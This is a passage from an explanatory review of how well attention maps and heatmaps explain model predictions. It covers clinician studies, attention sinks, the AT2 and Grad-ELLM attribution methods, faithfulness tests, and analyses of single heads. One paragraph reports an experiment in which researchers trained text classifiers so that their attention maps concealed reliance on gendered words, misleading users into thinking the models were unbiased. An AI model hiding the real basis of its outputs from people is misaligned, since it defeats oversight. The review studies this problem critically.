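People can compare the lengths of bars more precisely than shades of color, but the experts preferred color. They reported less mental demand with colored backgrounds than with plain text (37.2 against 46.1 on a 100-point scale). Yet they felt most successful and least frustrated with plain text, and Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts were used to it.

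The weights came from the transformer's last layer, averaged over heads. This is a poor way to trace a prediction back to words, so a better map might have been rated higher. The model's average F1 score was 0.97, which left little for an explanation to add. The results show how helpful the experts found the highlights, not whether the highlights helped them sort articles more accurately.

This last distinction matters because people's opinions and behavior can differ. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were skeptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Some newer tests still collect only opinions. For *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians compared pairs of attention maps for 20 cases, without knowing which model had produced each map, and chose the one that looked "more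 clinically reasonable and trustworthy". Hiding the source prevents favoritism, but the clinicians were still judging only plausibility.

### Do heatmaps improve diagnosis?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only two studies used attention maps, and most used gradient-based heatmaps such as Grad-CAM, so the evidence about attention is indirect.

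At first sight the results look good. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. But about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians, and the stronger studies of heatmaps were less encouraging:

- Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain scans. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and then only to 88.5% with a heatmap, which was not a significant gain. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.
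- Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave Grad-CAM heatmaps to 45 emergency physicians during routine work. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.
- Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

Jin and colleagues' design shows why a study needs a condition with the prediction alone. Without it, the heatmap would have been credited with the whole six-point gain. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9%. The radiologists always read the scans without the heatmap first, so some of the gain may come from seeing each scan twice.

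A heatmap could still be useful if it warned people about wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues found just six studies that tested safety explicitly, and only two reported a benefit. They also cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) with 92 radiologists, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

The review concludes that examples and concepts seem to help clinicians more than heatmaps do, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound with an average error of 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations based on typical examples did not significantly reduce the error further, though it raised the clinicians' confidence. In a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), radiologists were more accurate with explanations that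 pointed to features of the image than with ones based on typical examples.

### Sensible maps of bad reasons

Suppose a model must detect tumors on slides, and some slides have pen marks. Four combinations are possible:

| What the model used | Where the map falls | Faithful? | How it looks to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor | Tumor | Yes | Sensible |
| Pen mark | Pen mark | Yes | Wrong |
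| Pen mark | Tumor | No | Sensible |
| Tumor | Pen mark | No | Wrong |

The pathologist sees only the map, so they cannot tell the first case from the third. Choosing maps by how sensible they look would also reject the second map, the one that exposes the fault.

The third case is possible in practice. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers on gender-biased data, so their predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty for attention on these words. The models kept using the words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and users wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. Because these maps were made misleading on purpose, we can't infer from them how often misleading maps arise by accident.

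A map that looks wrong is also hard to interpret. In *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases*, two pathologists examined heatmaps from an attention model that detects the spread of ovarian cancer. They found that attention generally fell more on normal lymph node structure than on the cancer cells. The model may have relied on a false clue or on real changes in the surrounding tissue, or the heavily weighted patches may have had scores near zero and contributed little. Signed contributions would help separate the last possibility from the others, and editing or removing the tissue could test the first two.

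Abbaspour Onari and colleagues explain why human marks cannot decide such cases. A diagnosis can be checked against the patient's body and medical expertise, but an explanation is correct only if it matches what the model did. Consistent with this argument, Basu and Chakraborty found near-zero correlations between faithfulness and human agreement. Training with object outlines can also make a map match people's marks by design.

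Still, plausibility can carry useful information about a prediction. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that four AI systems diagnosed bowel polyps more accurately when more of the heatmap covered the polyp. A doctor could reasonably take a misplaced heatmap as a warning to be careful, although it would not explain how the system reached its answer. The link might exist because clear images produce both good heatmaps and good diagnoses, but the warning would still be useful.

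### Maps as pointers

Some users mainly want help finding the relevant part of an image or document. In the interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described heatmaps of chest X-rays as a way to locate and check what the AI had found. One said the heatmap "shows where AI is suspicious". A radiologist who finds a nodule at the marked spot can judge it directly and may not need to know how the software computed its score.

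This is a good defense of displaying a map, provided that developers test it as a guide to where to look. They would need to measure whether radiologists find abnormalities faster with the map and whether they overlook those it does not highlight. Faithfulness matters less here, since a map could lead a radiologist to the right place even if the model had used something else.

But some of the radiologists also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion, which a marked region does not show. The introduction to *SCALE* likewise says that an attention map of a tissue slide shows where the evidence is concentrated but not which features of the tissue matter. Marking a region also helps little when the user cannot judge it independently. A pathologist can check a patch for tumor cells, but may be unable to tell from it whether the TP53 gene is mutated. The user then has to trust the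 map, so its faithfulness matters again.

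## Large language models: reading sources and behaviour from attention

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model makes one for every token it writes. Each time, every attention head computes new weights over all the tokens so far. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so writing a 100-token summary of a 2,000-token article produces more than 200 million weights on the article alone.

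A user may look at attention weights to find which passage of a document an answer came from, and a researcher may use them to learn what a particular head does. Both are difficult because most of the weight often falls on a token that has nothing to do with the text.

### Attention sinks

Language models usually receive a special marker at the start of every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that Llama 3.1 405B gives this marker almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, a name from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). That paper reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token, except in the two bottom layers.

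Sinks are more common in larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 46% of heads give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share rises to 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, but the first token receives no information from them. If the first token is always the same marker, its vector is therefore the same for every text.

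Large attention weights on the first token have little effect. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), this token's key vectors are short but closely aligned with the queries, which produces high attention scores. Its value vectors are short too, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the output. BERT's separator token works similarly.

A head's attention weights must sum to one, but the head can still contribute almost nothing by putting its weight on the sink. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head has little effect when it attends to the marker.

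Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this option because repeated mixing would make all the tokens' vectors too similar. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the marker was missing. They also trained small models with the marker always first. Leaving it out afterwards raised one model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A removal test would therefore rank the marker as extremely important, even though it carries no information about the text.

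*BOS Summary* (2026) cites some recent work arguing that sinks hold global information that shapes the output. A sink can hold information about a particular prompt if it forms later in the input, such as on an uninformative image patch, but not if it is a fixed marker in first position.

Hiding the sink and rescaling the other weights can create a new error. Suppose one head is nearly idle and another is active:

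| | First token | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Active head | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Average after removing the first token and rescaling each head | – | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Rescaling gives the idle head as much influence as the active one, and passage A now ranks first. Averaging the original weights and leaving the first token out of the display is safer, but this still treats every head as equally informative about sources.

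### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that replaces the plain average over attention heads with a learned one. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a football report and asked how long a player's shortest field goal was. It answers "21 yards" and adds that his three field goals measured 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attends to exactly those three numbers in the report, while others attend to unrelated words. The average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

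AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ. The score of a source s, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer sentence. The coefficients come from removal experiments:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each response, block attention to a random half of the source tokens and record the probability that the model gives to each response sentence. Do this 32 times.
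3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate with the recorded probabilities (on a log-odds scale).

The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from the plain average.

This takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring the sources of a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. The alternative, direct removal, fits a separate linear model for each new response, as LIME does, and needs at least 32 runs for similar quality. AT2 therefore takes less computation in total after about 2,000 responses.

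Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The first, much like comprehensiveness, removes the five highest-scored sources and measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls. The second removes random sets of sources and checks whether the summed scores rank the resulting probabilities correctly. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also tested a reasoning model to find which of its written thoughts the final answer depended on.

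AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient measure, and it did about as well as removing sources directly over many runs. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

The scores also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages that are mixed with irrelevant ones. The models answered again from only the highest-scored passages, and AT2's scores helped more than those from average attention or direct removal with 32 runs.

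These results show that attention weights contain usable information about sources, and that averaging all the heads hides much of it. But AT2's coefficients come from removal experiments, so the results do not show that the weights explain an answer by themselves. The tests also remove sources, which gives AT2 an advantage over methods not trained on removals.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. The scores add up, so they cannot represent interactions, such as that between two passages that state the same fact. Attention also reflects all the candidates for the next word. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it writes.

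A user who treats the highest-scored passage as a citation should also check it, because a passage can influence a statement without supporting it, and a model can misread the passage it relied on.

### Grad-ELLM: attention multiplied by gradients

AT2 learns one coefficient per head for all texts. Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, instead uses gradients to find out what matters for each new token. In a given layer, the score of input token i is

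max(0, λᵢ (g·vᵢ))

Here λᵢ is a weight based on attention, vᵢ is the token's value vector, and g is the gradient of the new token's score with respect to the attention layer's output. Grad-ELLM then combines the scores across layers.

This is close to a word's contribution in the headline example, with g in place of the output layer's parameters. For the label "negative", "wastes" would keep its score and the other two words would get zero. The map would correctly mark "wastes" but could not show that "talent" counted against the label.

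Huang and Chan compute the weights λᵢ by rescaling the raw attention scores to run from 0 to 1, because they consider the softmax weights that the model used too concentrated. For raw scores of 8, 3, 2 and 0, softmax gives the first token 99% of the weight, while rescaling gives the four tokens 1, 0.38, 0.25 and 0. Rescaling makes more tokens visible, but the map then reflects the sum that the model computed less closely.

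### A test that rewarded keeping more words

To test Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan started from two scores that Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. These scores avoid choosing a fixed number of top words. Each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its importance score, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. If d is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the altered text and for the full text, then

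soft sufficiency = max(0, d(empty text) − d(kept words)) / d(empty text)

Soft comprehensiveness is the distance after removing words according to their scores, divided by the distance for an empty text. Higher values are better for both measures.

The flaw is that a method whose scores are higher on average keeps more words, which preserves the prediction better even if it chooses the words badly. The table shows the original scores for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews.

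| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on sufficiency, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM's first place is just as doubtful because it kept more than three times as many words as attention did.

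The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.36. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the words' ranking by score doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. The table gives averages over five datasets, one for Llama-3.1-8B and one for Mistral-7B, with the lower figure first.

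| Method | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.454, 0.487 | 0.520, 0.919 |
| Input times gradient | 0.467, 0.504 | 0.493, 0.878 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458, 0.504 | 0.499, 0.864 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.461, 0.493 | 0.507, 0.768 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.463, 0.495 | 0.516, 0.766 |
| Random scores | 0.365, 0.427 | 0.499, 0.779 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should. The other methods in the table are nearly tied, and last-layer attention does slightly better than Grad-ELLM.

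Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but the evidence is weak. Its average of 0.919 for one model depends on its score of 2.398 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, that average would be 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention. For the other model, Grad-ELLM's average is only 0.02 higher than that of random scores.

Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They cannot tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the top words wrongly. These tests give little support for reading the few darkest words on a map as the most important evidence.

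### What single heads do

Some researchers study attention heads one at a time instead of combining them. They often find a head that matters for a task and name it after that task, but the name may not fit what the head does elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for checking this across a broad range of text, with case studies from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's overall behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

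Earlier work found that one of these heads measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. *HeadVis* shows that the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Even this description is incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, although the model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

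Another head appears to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. It had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained one. Luger and colleagues think the copying is a single general behavior, though they are not fully convinced.

A third head attends to things that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one of the cities is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

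The head's behavior on ordinary text was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. To explain this, the researchers used a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which breaks down a raw attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in the model's vectors that stand for recognizable properties. The vector at "a" contained a feature for Zambia because an earlier head had copied it there from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

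An attention map would shade "a" without showing why. The weight accurately shows which vector the head attended to, but the word at that position is the wrong label for the information in the vector. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing in recurrent encoders, and here researchers traced it between two specific heads.

Luger and colleagues chose the three heads from one model as instructive cases, so the heads don't show how common each problem is. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool that lets other researchers examine more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

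The findings are also relevant to AT2. If a head has several unrelated behaviors, its attention weights may indicate sources in one kind of text but not in another, yet AT2 gives the head the same coefficient in both.

### Replacing heads with programs

A description of an attention head is more convincing if it can replace the head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested this with short Python programs. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave a summary to a language model, which wrote a program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The model then revised the program once, using information about where it had failed. The 1,664 final programs cover every head in BERT and three text generators, and cost about $150 in total.

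To compare a program's table of weights Â with the real table A, they divide the overlap by the combined total:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. With the best program for each head, the mean score was 79% for Llama-3B. For GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the mean scores are 69% and 74% in the paper's main text but 61% and 67% in its appendix. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head.

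Attention sinks make high scores easier to reach. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, a program that always picks the first token scores 0.8/1.2, again 67%. The paper's random and uniform baselines do not include this rule. Many of the best-fitting programs for GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token.

The replacement test is therefore more informative. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention weights in the running model with the programs' weights, starting with the best-fitting heads, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Replacing only 5 to 10% of heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%, so the attention pattern matters.

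Setting the heads' outputs to zero is a stronger comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this raised perplexity more than replacing the heads with programs did, at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two methods did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which contribute little to the model.

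The models could also answer questions about as well as before with 30 to 40% of their heads replaced by programs. But GPT-2 did almost as well with up to about half of the same heads removed, and TinyLlama with up to about a third removed. So accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that the programs capture what those heads do.

A successful program explains where a head attends but not what the head passes on, because the value vectors still come from the original network. Explaining the weights is also different from using them to explain an answer. Many heads seem to follow simple rules, such as attending to the first or previous token, and a large weight from such a head may reflect only a token's position.

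### A model designed for faithful explanations

AT2 and Grad-ELLM are methods for explaining models that have already been trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that developers should instead train models so that particular explanations are faithful. By its definition, from the first section, an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance (agreement) and if training covered that kind of intervention (validity).

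The paper's model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in text in which a mask token replaces some of the words. Masking a word is therefore a familiar change to its input, which helps make masking a valid test.

To meet the agreement condition, a module just before the output layer splits the model's vector into a sum of labeled concepts, unlabeled concepts and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so a token's score is the sum of the contributions from each part. Suppose the score for "goal" is 5.0, with 3.0 from a football concept, 1.5 from unlabeled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Switching off the football concept while holding the rest fixed lowers the score to exactly 2.0.

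The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Training therefore discourages the model from relying on the remainder. The paper's fuller definition of an interpretable model also requires the named parts to account for enough of the prediction. As with RETAIN, an exact contribution does not show what caused it. If the football concept accounts for 3.0 points, the user still needs to know which words activated it.

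Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients for that question, with the mask token as the baseline. Only the ends of the path from the mask to the actual word are familiar to the model, because training inputs contain either a mask or a word, never a blend of the two. The paper nevertheless describes the whole path as familiar. Integrated gradients is also not guaranteed to predict the effect of masking a single word accurately, so the agreement between its predictions and the actual effect still needs testing.

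Steerling-8B uses attention to compute its predictions, but its explanations do not use attention weights. The paper says that its guarantees do not extend to every attention head. The model's benchmark scores came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The two conditions also show what attention lacks. A weight of 0.3 on a passage does not predict any particular change in the output, so an intervention has no prediction to test. AT2's coefficients turn the weights into predictions, and its test with random removals checks whether those predictions are in the right order, but not whether they are the right size. Validity remains uncertain for AT2, because ordinary language models are not trained on texts with half their tokens blocked.
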